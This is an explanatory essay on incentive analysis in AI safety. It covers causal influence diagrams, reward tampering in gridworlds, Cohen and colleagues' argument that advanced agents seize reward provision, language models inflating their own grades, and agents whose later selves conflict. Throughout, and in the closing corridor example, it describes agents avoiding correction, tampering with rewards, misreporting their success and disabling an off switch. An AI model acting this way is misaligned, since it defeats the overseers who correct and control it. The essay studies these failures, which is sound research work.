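*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a graph whose arrows never form a loop. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, diamond utility nodes for what the agent tries to maximise, and circular chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the first variable can directly affect the second. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the first variable when it chooses. The agent's policy can depend only on variables that it knows in this way.

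One of their examples is an algorithm that chooses posts to show a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, and an information link runs from the model to the choice of posts. The posts and the original opinions affect the user's later opinions, and the posts and these later opinions affect the clicks. The designers want the algorithm to match its posts to the user's opinions, but they don't want it to change those opinions to get more clicks.

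An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if its influence on $X$ makes a difference to its utility. To make this precise, Everitt and colleagues compare the normal result of the agent's decision with an imaginary one. In the imaginary case, $X$ takes the value it would have had after some other decision $d$, while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually made. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

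$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid pa^D]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid pa^D]$$

where $U$ is total utility, $U_{X_d}$ is total utility in the imaginary case, and $pa^D$ is what the agent knows when it decides.

Suppose the algorithm can show a calm post or an angry one. The user clicks on calm posts 40% of the time. An angry post makes the user angry, and an angry user clicks on it 70% of the time, whereas a calm user would click on it only 30%. The best choice is therefore the angry post, with a click rate of 70%. If the user saw the angry post but kept the opinions that a calm post would have left, the click rate would be 30%. Because these two rates differ, the algorithm has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

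Now suppose that calm users also click on angry posts 70% of the time. The algorithm still shows the angry post and makes the user angry, but the anger no longer affects its score. The anger is therefore a side effect, and the algorithm has no instrumental control incentive. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a broader "impact incentive" that also covers side effects.

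Under the formula, an agent has an incentive whenever its influence matters, whether or not that influence helps it. If angry users clicked on angry posts 60% of the time and calm users did so 80% of the time, the algorithm would still show the angry post. It would count as having an incentive on the user's opinions even though the anger reduces clicks. In that case, it would have a reason to keep the user calm, if it could do so while still showing angry posts.

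### What the arrows can and cannot prove

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path (a route that follows the arrows) leads from the decision to $X$ and on to a utility node. If no directed path leads from the decision to $X$, the agent's choice doesn't affect $X$. If none leads from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ doesn't affect the score. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

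In the example, the test allows an incentive to control the user's later opinions. It rules out an incentive to control the original opinions, because the algorithm cannot change what the user thought before it acted.

The incentive can be absent even when the diagram has such a path. An arrow means only that one variable can affect another, and the actual probabilities may make the connection irrelevant, as when angry and calm users click equally often. Everitt and colleagues prove that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of probabilities produces the incentive. No test based on the arrows alone could therefore rule out more cases, but showing that the incentive is present requires more information than the arrows provide.

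*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) used an earlier, broader definition, under which an agent has an "intervention incentive" on any variable that it would benefit from being able to set at will. Under this definition, the algorithm could have an intervention incentive on the user's original opinions, even though it cannot change them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised the definition for including things an agent cannot feasibly achieve, and so overstating the incentives that shape its policy.

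The test can also guide a system's design. Designers could reward the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The user's later opinions would then have no path to utility, so the algorithm would gain nothing by changing them. But if the model were trained on data from users who had already read hundreds of angry posts, its predictions would include the effect of those posts, and the algorithm might again do best by showing posts that appeal to angry people.

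This analysis depends on drawing the right arrows in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues think this is easier for artificial agents than for many other systems, because some of the causal relationships follow from the design. The diagrams cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and they are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

### Tampering with the reward function

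*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to study agents that act over many steps. It distinguishes the reward function the designers intend, with parameters $\Theta^R_*$, from the one actually running at step $t$, with parameters $\Theta^R_t$. In state $S_t$, the agent observes the reward $R(S_t;\Theta^R_t)$, but the designers want it to maximise $R(S_t;\Theta^R_*)$.

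An agent tampers with its reward function if it changes the implemented function, or interferes with the feedback that trains that function, in a way the designers were relying on the agent to avoid. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use this to set its own score. An agent can instead tamper with the function's inputs. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The coding agent that deleted the markers its scoring function relied on was also tampering with inputs.

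Exploiting a badly written reward function is not tampering of either kind. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it picks up might empty the bin and pick the rubbish up again. This is cheating, but the robot has not interfered with its reward function or sensors.

The main example in the paper is a small grid on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each step the agent observes the reward

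$$R_t=\Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t}\times(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta^R_{\text{rock},t}\times(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each of the two parameters is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid. When the agent stands on a parameter's tile, that parameter changes sign. At the start, the parameters wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets the parameters to their intended values.

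Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and all three fit in the goal area. The table gives the reward per step once the agent has finished moving things.

| What the agent does | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | What it collects | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and both parameter tiles | −1 | +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
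| Sets both parameters to +1 | +1 | +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

An optimal standard reinforcement-learning agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. The designers want the agent's first action to affect its reward by changing the state of the grid, which is the path $A_1\to S_2\to R_2$ in the diagram. But the action can also affect the reward by changing the reward function, along the path $A_1\to\Theta^R_2\to R_2$. This second path means only that tampering might increase the agent's reward, and the figures in the table show that here it does. Tampering would not increase the reward if the implemented function already gave every state the maximum.

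The rules of the grid do not mark the parameter tiles as special. The same grid could be a puzzle in which the player is supposed to flip the switches. Whether an agent has tampered therefore depends on which part of the world people treat as the reward function and what they assumed the agent would not do.

An agent that scores predicted futures by its current reward function has no path of this kind to its reward, though its later selves may then work against it. The agent can still gain by giving that function false information.

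### Rewards based on beliefs

In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in its latest view of the goal area. Visiting a certain tile adds a fake diamond to this view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The path is $A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2$, where $\Theta^O_2$ describes how the observation $O_2$ depends on the state of the grid.

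The agent has a stronger reason to tamper if the reward function has its own camera, because the agent can then cover that camera and still see where it is going.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function with access to the whole history of actions and observations could solve the problem in principle. In this grid, such a function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, moves right and then stops, which is the best way to collect the diamond. But designers who already know the right sequence of actions would do better to program it directly.

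Hibbard's more practical remedy is to score the world as the agent believes it to be. At each step the agent's predictive model summarises its history in a belief state, such as a probability for each possible arrangement of the grid, and the reward function scores this belief state. Suppose the agent has just taped four fake diamonds to its lens, and gives each a 1% chance of hiding a real one in the goal area. A reward function that counts the diamonds in view gives a reward of 4. One that counts the diamonds the agent expects to be in the goal area gives only 0.04, so the agent would do better to push a real diamond into place, for a reward of about 1.

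The reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models but kept the same reward function, it would start being rewarded for the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent any change to its model, including useful retraining. An agent that plans as though its model will never change has no such reason to prevent changes, as long as other parts of the world cannot respond to the model directly.

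The belief state must also track what matters for the task. A model trained only to predict observations needs to represent the real diamonds only if they might affect something the agent will see. In the grid they might, because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it at any time (trying to add a fifth fake diamond removes all the fakes). An agent that could permanently replace its camera feed would be more worrying, because its model could then predict every later observation without representing any real diamonds.

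### Learning a reward function without influencing it

Designers often don't know how to write down the reward function they want, so they let the agent learn it from people. This gives the agent another way to tamper, because it may be able to influence what it learns. In the first grid, the agent could avoid correction by avoiding the user. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while already pursuing it. Everitt and colleagues take the term "uninfluenceable" from that paper and use it for a learning process whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does.

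In one form of uninfluenceable learning, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward itself and treats what the user says as evidence about it. The user's messages affect the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence them is to make them more informative about the intended reward. Similarly, a compass affects a hiker's journey only through the routes she chooses, so she has a reason to make it more accurate but not to bend the needle towards the route she would prefer.

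Suppose the agent has 20 steps and thinks it equally likely that the user wants a diamond or a rock. Each step, it earns 1 if the right object is in the goal area and loses 1 if the wrong one is. If the agent guesses, its expected reward is 0. If it takes three steps to find out from the user and can then put the right object in place at once, it earns 17. Forging a request for rocks would not help, because the agent would know it had written the request itself and would still think each object equally likely.

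This works only if the agent knows how messages relate to what the user wants. The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it cannot learn this relationship from experience, and the designers have to specify it. If they assume that every message comes from a user who is right 95% of the time, a corrupted message in favor of rocks will raise the agent's probability that the user wants rocks from 50% to 95%. If they instead treat a genuine correction as noise, the agent will ignore it.

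The other form of uninfluenceable learning avoids this problem. The designers choose a fixed safe policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed that policy from the start. The idea comes partly from *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which aims to make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. In the first grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user's corrections work can predict that this policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds. It then collects diamonds whether or not it has visited the user.

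This agent can learn from experience how people update its reward function, as long as they would update it the same way in the actual and imaginary cases. Its only reason to influence the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the imaginary one. But it may ignore a correction that its own behaviour made necessary. Suppose it breaks a vase and the user tells it to protect vases. Under the safe policy, the vase would have survived and the user would never have mentioned vases, so the agent may disregard the instruction.

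Both kinds of agent can plan for their reward function turning out differently from what they expect, and this may make them more careful about side effects. Both also have a reason to gather information, which can be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates the user about his preferences. In the earlier example, an agent would gain two steps of reward if it could get its answer in one step by waking the user instead of waiting three. It would let him sleep only if the reward functions it considered possible gave enough weight to his sleep.

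### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

A causal diagram can contain a path through the reward function without showing whether a particular agent will use that path. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would. Their agent has to learn its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, it has to work out what satisfied them. It might conclude that the state of the world satisfied them, or that sending the reward did. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because every sign of their satisfaction reaches the agent as a reward.

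Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward when its owner sees a tidy room and presses a button. The robot gives probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that the tidy room earns the reward and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the signal from the button does. Cleaning earns 0.6 per step on either hypothesis. If the robot spends one step pressing the button itself, it earns nothing for that step on the first hypothesis. On the second it earns 1, and can go on pressing the button for 1 per step. With $N$ steps left, all weighted equally, the expected gain from this experiment is

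$$0.1\times0.4N-0.9\times0.6=0.04N-0.54$$

The experiment is therefore worthwhile if the robot has at least 14 steps left. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is about 39. The robot will also find that it works, because the signal actually delivers the reward.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay about the paper, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the paper's conclusion. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, and it must recognise when learning more is worth the sacrifice. It must not start with a strong bias towards the goal its designers intended. Testing the two hypotheses must have little downside, as is the case with pressing the button. The agent's range of actions must be wide enough to include some way of taking over the reward. The agent must also be able to defeat people who try to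 stop it.

The assumption about bias is less demanding when the agent plans further ahead. If the robot gave the second hypothesis a probability of only 1 in 100,000, the experiment would still be worthwhile with a little over 150,000 steps left. A robot that plans only ten steps ahead would not try the experiment even at the original probability of 0.1. Cohen and colleagues discuss this kind of short-sightedness as one of several remedies, and they raise concerns about each. Another remedy is to have the agent infer its goal from human behaviour, much as a direct learner does. But if no observation can refute the wrong hypothesis, the designers have to exclude it when they specify how the evidence relates to the goal.

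Cohen's essay draws a much stronger conclusion from the same assumptions, claiming that such an agent would cause everyone to die and putting the probability of this kind of catastrophe above 35%. This conclusion also requires the agent to make its reward ever more secure by continually acquiring resources that people need to survive, because taking control of a button does not in itself threaten anyone.

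### Does a trained agent aim at reward?

Cohen and colleagues' argument is about agents that plan to obtain reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. Many training methods make the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. When designers reward a network for putting rubbish away, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and steer towards it. This process does not require the network to represent the reward or pursue it.

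If the cleaning robot starts training with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button at each step, it has about a 99% chance of completing 10,000 steps without pressing it. In that case, training would never reinforce pressing the button. A robot that had come to care about tidy rooms might even avoid the button, because it could foresee that the extra reward would train it to stop cleaning.

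Turner's objection is about the diagram's utility node, which represents what we assume the agent maximises. If the trained robot aims at tidy rooms, that node should represent tidiness instead of reward, so a path from the robot's actions to its reward is no longer evidence that it has a reason to tamper.

Turner later clarified that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict the results of actions. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* replies that the objection therefore does not apply to agents that choose actions by predicting their outcomes, and doubts that it applies to any highly capable agent. Cohen and colleagues' agent makes such predictions, so Turner's objection challenges the assumption that ordinary training will produce such an agent, but not their argument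 about the agent itself.

Another contributor to the same discussion argues that even a model-free method can produce a policy that aims at reward. Suppose one of two levers pays out half the time and the other never does, and the levers occasionally swap roles. After five failures in a row, a player who thought there was a 5% chance that the levers had just swapped should raise that probability to about 63% and try the other lever. After four failures, the probability is only 46%. A network that trains on this game for long enough can learn to switch after five failures, since that earns the most reward. It has then learned to predict which lever will give reward and choose it, even though the training method contains no model of the levers.

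This shows that training can produce a reward-seeking policy, but tracking reward was the only way to do well in the game. A robot that gets the same reward for the same kind of cleaning throughout training has much less need to learn to track reward.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, test what happens when a model can set its own reward during training. They start with a lemma. Suppose one action is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions earn at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Then an optimal agent values the first action at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ more than any honest one. The lemma follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the paper's interest lies in its experiment.

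They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, one of the policy-gradient methods that Turner's objection covers. In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the causal diagram had an arrow from the grade to the reward.

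When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the control condition. In the selfgrade condition, the gap between grades and accuracy was largest for summaries, at about 0.92, compared with about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn to do the task while exaggerating its success.

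In the honest condition, high grades earned models no extra reward, yet models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. On the other two tasks, the gap was close to zero or negative. The link between grade and reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap on summaries. Some of the remaining gap may come from ROUGE, the measure Africa and Ting used to score summaries. ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can get a low score.

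The experiment is good evidence that training will exploit a direct path from a model's output to its reward, but weaker evidence that the models were aiming at reward. Every answer included a grade, so the models did not have to discover a way to tamper. REINFORCE makes high grades more likely whenever they earn more reward than low ones. Turner's account also predicts this result.

Africa and Ting found that cutting the link removed the extra inflation, but they warn that this may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understands its situation might give itself high grades to influence whether people trust it, deploy it or use its answers to train later models. A diagram would still show a path from the grade to what the model wants, through the decisions of the people who read the grade.

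## One agent treated as several players over time

An agent that scores the future by its current reward function gains nothing by replacing that function with a more generous one. But if the function does change, the agent's earlier and later selves will have different goals, even if both plan perfectly, and the later self may undo the earlier one's work. Economists have long studied a similar problem in people whose preferences change over time. One way to handle it is to treat the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game, and to ask what the first player should do given how the later ones will respond.

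### Plans that the agent will not keep

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study agents whose discounting changes as they get older. If $d_t^k$ is the weight that the agent gives at step $k$ to a reward at step $t$, the agent at step $k$ values a sequence of rewards at

$$\sum_{t=k}^{\infty}d_t^k\,r_t$$

An agent is time-inconsistent if its preference between plans can change over time even when nothing unexpected happens. For example, many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $n$ days away the weight $1/(1+\kappa n)$, produces this reversal. If $\kappa$ is 0.2, the \$110 is at first worth about 15.3 and the \$100 about 14.3, so the person prefers the \$110. Thirty days later, the \$100 is worth 100 and the \$110 only about 91.7.

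Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if the weights it later gives to rewards are proportional to its original ones, so that $d_t^k=\alpha_k d_t^1$ for every $t\ge k$. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only discounting by a constant factor meets this condition. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed date is also consistent, because that date doesn't move, but an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead is not.

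Such an agent can do extremely badly. Suppose it cares only about the present step and the next, and at step $t$ it can either stop and collect $t/(t+1)$ or carry on and collect nothing yet. At step 1 it prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it carries on. At step 2 it prefers 3/4 at the next step to 2/3 now, and so on, so it never collects anything. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would stop at step 3 and collect 3/4. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead discount inconsistently in the same way, but Lattimore and Hutter think this inconsistency seldom does serious harm, presumably because few games reward delay like this.

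Slight inconsistency is much less dangerous. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, judged by the first self's weights, is bounded by the total difference between the selves' weights. Rounding errors in a discount factor therefore cannot cause a large loss.

### Playing against later selves

An agent that knows how its preferences will change can plan for the change. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent's first self weights the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. Its second self weights the rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. The agent can move down immediately, or move right and choose again at step 2.

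| Plan | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move down | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | No choice to make |
| Move right, then take the quick reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Move right, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self most wants to move right and then wait. If it assumes that its second self will wait, it moves right, but the second self takes the quick reward and the first self gets 5 instead of 9. If it works backwards from the second self's choice, it sees that moving right will yield only 5, so it moves down for 8.

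The first self could do better still by binding the second. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) distinguishes a "pre-committer", which follows the plan that is best from where it starts, from a "sophisticated" agent, which finds an equilibrium among its selves. Here pre-commitment would be worth 9, so the first self should be willing to give up to 1 unit of utility to obtain it. An artificial agent could pre-commit by rewriting its own weights so that they never change. Omohundro's agents protect their goals for much the same reason.

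Lattimore and Hutter use a subgame-perfect equilibrium as their solution, meaning a policy under which no self, after any history, would do better by changing its own action while all the other selves kept to the policy. They prove that such a policy exists whenever the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expected value of the distant future shrinks to zero. The proof first sets all rewards after some step to zero, so that one can work backwards from the end. It then moves the cut-off ever later and shows that some sequence of the resulting policies converges to an equilibrium for the endless game.

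But there may be several equilibria. In the example where the agent never stopped, one equilibrium is to stop at every odd step and another is to stop at every even step. In the first, the agent stops at once for 1/2, because it knows that its next self would carry on. In the second, it carries on and its next self stops for 2/3. Both are stable, but the first self prefers the second equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose between them because it moves first, but they regard the existence of several equilibria as another reason to avoid time-inconsistent discounting.

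An agent in equilibrium can also behave in a way that no maximiser of a single set of weights would. Suppose the quick reward in the table falls from 3 to 1. The second self now values that reward at 3 and waiting at 6, so it waits, and the first self moves right for 9. The agent switches from moving down to moving right because an option it was not going to take got worse. An agent that compared whole plans by one fixed set of weights would not switch, except possibly between tied plans.

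It is then unclear what counts as good behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of an agent that wants to buy a gym membership and then exercise, but prefers to go home once it has bought the membership. With such preferences, the paper notes, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) models an agent that knows how its discount factor will change, much as a young person might learn from older people how priorities change in middle age. The paper treats the equilibrium as a compromise between the agent's selves. But in the table above, the equilibrium is hardly a compromise, since the first self prevents the second from having a choice.

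### Scoring the future by the current reward function

Reward functions that change create the same kind of conflict. A standard reinforcement-learning agent at step $k$ scores each future state by the reward function that will be running when it gets there. Under current-reward-function optimisation, it scores them all by the function running now. In the notation that Everitt and colleagues use for reward tampering, the objective changes as follows:

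$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t^R)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k^R)$$

Only the index on $\Theta^R$ differs, but this removes the agent's incentive to tamper with its reward function for higher scores. The agent at step $k$ might score higher under a different $\Theta_k^R$, but that function is already in place when it acts. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines.

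*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) demonstrates another fault in the old objective, using an assistant that can influence what a person wants. Suppose the person at first scores being left alone at 1 per step and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they score being left alone at 10 and being influenced at 9, but their original preferences return unless the assistant keeps influencing them. If each step is scored by the person's preferences at the time, constant influence over ten steps totals 0 + 9 × 9 = 81, while leaving the person alone totals 10. The old objective therefore ranks influence higher, even though the person would rather be left alone under both sets of preferences. This happens because it adds scores from different selves as if they were on a common scale.

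Current-reward-function optimisation avoids adding up different selves' scores, but it leaves the selves in conflict. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area. If its reward function then changed to favour diamonds, it would push the rocks out again. The agent chooses its action at step 1 to serve $\Theta_1^R$ and its action at step 2 to serve $\Theta_2^R$, so it is effectively a sequence of players with different goals.

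In this game, the agent's actions can change its reward function, so its first self can also choose what its second self will want. Lattimore and Hutter's agent can only plan around its second self, because its preferences change on a schedule it cannot alter.

### The path through the later self

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent that optimise the current reward function. A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) takes into account that its later selves may pursue a different function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current self controlled all its later actions.

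The causal influence diagram for a TI-considering agent has more than one player. With three states and two actions, player 1 chooses $A_1^1$ and player 2 chooses $A_2^2$, where the superscript marks the player who owns the node. Arrows run from player 1's action to the next state $S_2$ and the next reward function $\Theta_2^R$. Player 2 sees both before acting. Arrows from $S_2$ and player 2's action lead to the final state $S_3$. Player 1's utility nodes receive arrows from the states and $\Theta_1^R$, and player 2's utility node receives arrows from $S_3$ and $\Theta_2^R$.

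No arrow leads directly from $\Theta_2^R$ to player 1's utility, since player 1 scores everything by $\Theta_1^R$. But there is a longer route:

$$A_1^1\to\Theta_2^R\to A_2^2\to S_3\to R_3^1$$

Player 1 can affect the next reward function, which determines what player 2 tries to achieve. Player 2's goal in turn affects the final state, which player 1 cares about. Player 1 may therefore have a reason to keep the reward function as it is, so that player 2 will work for player 1's goal. The last player has no such reason, because nobody acts after it.

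The diagram for the TI-ignoring agent has only one player. Player 1 chooses both actions, $A_1^1$ and $A_2^1$, and $\Theta_1^R$ scores every state. The first action can still change $\Theta_2^R$, but no arrow runs from $\Theta_2^R$ to the second action, because the agent plans as if it would keep its current goal and never see the new one. No path through $\Theta_2^R$ reaches a utility node. The final state in this diagram is hypothetical, since in reality the agent will choose its second action using whatever reward function it has by then.

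The two agents also calculate differently. The TI-considering agent works backwards from the last step, as in Lattimore and Hutter's game. At each step, it finds the best action for every state and every reward function it might have at that point. The grid has four possible reward functions, so the agent has to solve for all four at every step. The TI-ignoring agent looks for the policy that scores best by its current reward function, and doesn't need to predict how that function will change.

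### When the diagrams are right

These conclusions depend on the diagrams leaving out certain arrows. Everitt and colleagues justify the omissions with three assumptions, which together correspond to modification-independence in the earlier work on self-modification.

The first assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning that it can affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the function and respond to it. An agent, even a TI-ignoring one, might then adopt a more cooperative reward function to persuade them to work with it.

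The second is that the reward functions are uninformative about how the state will change:

$$P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t,\Theta_{1:t}^R)=P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t)$$

This fails if the agent can learn something useful from the way its reward function changes. A TI-considering agent might alter its reward function just to see how the user corrects it, if the correction would help it predict what the user will do next. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to do this because it plans as if its later selves would never see the later reward functions.

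The third assumption is that the reward functions are state-based, meaning that the reward for step $t$ must depend on the state at step $t$ and not on which reward function is running then. Suppose the designers add a bonus of 1 for every step at which the running function still matches the factory settings. The reward that the current function assigns to later steps then depends on which function is running at those steps, so both kinds of agent have a reason to prevent an update.

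With these assumptions in place, Everitt and colleagues make the following claims:

- Claim 2: if the reward functions are private, uninformative and state-based, the only instrumental goal that a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it.
- Claim 3: if the reward functions are private and state-based, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function.

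"Preserve" has a slightly loose meaning in Claim 2. The agent wants every policy that is best by the later function to also be best by its present one, so it could accept a change that doubled every score.

Under Claim 3, the agent has no reason to influence the function, but it can still change the function by accident. If the quickest way to a rock crossed one of the parameter tiles, a TI-ignoring agent would walk over that tile and flip the parameter.

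### Rocks or diamonds

In the grid, the reward function wrongly favours rocks at first, and visiting the user corrects it. An optimal TI-considering agent gathers rocks and avoids the user and the parameter tiles. With one diamond and two rocks available, it expects a reward of 2 per step from the rocks. If the user corrected the reward function, the agent's later self would collect the diamond and leave the rocks, which the original function scores at −1 per step. The correction would reduce the agent's reward by 3 per step under the original function. If walking around the user delays the rocks by two steps, the agent loses 4, so the detour is worthwhile if the correction would otherwise affect at least two steps.

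An optimal TI-ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks. But it has no reason to walk around the user, so the user corrects it on the way and it then gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

This good result depends partly on the layout. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting tile and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the most direct route passes through the user's tile. A TI-ignoring agent has no more reason to seek correction than to avoid it. If the user stood in a distant corner, the agent would gather rocks like the other agent.

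The same indifference makes it a poor learner of its own goal. Suppose again that the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want a diamond or a rock. If it scores every plan by its present estimate, the two objects are worth the same, and it sees no benefit in asking which one the user wants. Everitt and colleagues warn that programmers trying to build a direct learner can produce a TI-ignoring agent by mistake if they have the agent make its best guess at the goal and then plan with that guess. A true direct learner has to consider what it would learn along each possible future.

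Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two approaches. An agent could learn its goal by a process that it has no reason to bias, while ignoring any future change to that process. It would then have a reason to ask questions, but none to stop its designers from replacing the learning process if it went wrong. The designers could also make the process always return the current reward function, which would turn the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring one.

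### A defect in one analysis and a merit in the other

The TI-considering agent is essentially the realistic agent from the work on self-modification, and the TI-ignoring agent resembles the ignorant one. Everitt and colleagues presented the ignorant agent's failure to account for its own future changes as a fault, but in the work on reward tampering, the same property makes the agent safe to correct.

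The two analyses use different standards to judge the agents. The earlier one assumes the original utility function is what the designers want, so changing it can only do harm, and an agent that fails to foresee the harm is defective. In the grid, the original reward function is wrong, and the designers judge the agent by the function they intended. The most important change there is a correction, and an agent that foresees it will resist.

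Which agent is better therefore depends on how likely the designers are to have made a mistake. Suppose an agent with a wrong goal loses 3.6 units of value, as the chess agent did through its bad rewrite, and a correct goal has a 5% chance of being corrupted by accident if the agent does nothing to protect it. If the designers think there is a 20% chance that the original goal is wrong, a TI-considering agent that always resists correction has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72. A TI-ignoring agent that always accepts correction has an expected loss of only 0.8 × 0.05 × 3.6, or about 0.14. If the chance of a mistake is 1%, the losses are about 0.04 and 0.18, so the TI-considering agent is better.

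I think mistakes in the original goal are the more serious worry for most complicated tasks, which favours the TI-ignoring design. But this calculation covers only accidents. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to guard its reward function against someone who wants to misuse it, so people would have to protect it.

### Which learning algorithms foresee interference

Designers may end up with one kind of agent or the other without choosing it, because which kind they get can depend on a detail of the learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions do not always happen, for example because a supervisor overrides a dangerous move or damage makes a robot's arm unreliable. Langlois and Everitt extend the usual Markov decision process with a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, which gives the probability that action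 $a$ happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The modification can depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects it before letting the agent proceed.

This is a change of action and not of reward function, but it raises the same question of whether the agent plans for a future in which its current policy is not in control. Langlois and Everitt show that the answer depends on how an algorithm estimates the value of the next state. After each step, the algorithms they study move their estimate for the latest action towards the reward $R$ plus the discounted value of the next state $S'$:

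- Q-learning uses $R+\gamma\max_a Q(S',a)$, the value of the best action available there.
- Virtual Sarsa uses $R+\gamma Q(S',A')$, where $A'$ is an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the same formula, but $A'$ is the action that actually happens.

Suppose a robot must pass through a corridor. Going on from there is worth 10, but half the time a supervisor stops the robot for good, which is worth 0. Q-learning values the corridor at 10, because going on is the best action. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the corridor is then worth 9, while first spending a step to disable the off switch is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Empirical Sarsa learns that the robot often gets stopped, so it values the corridor at 5 and entering it at 4.5. The robot then disables the switch, because doing so is still worth 8.1.

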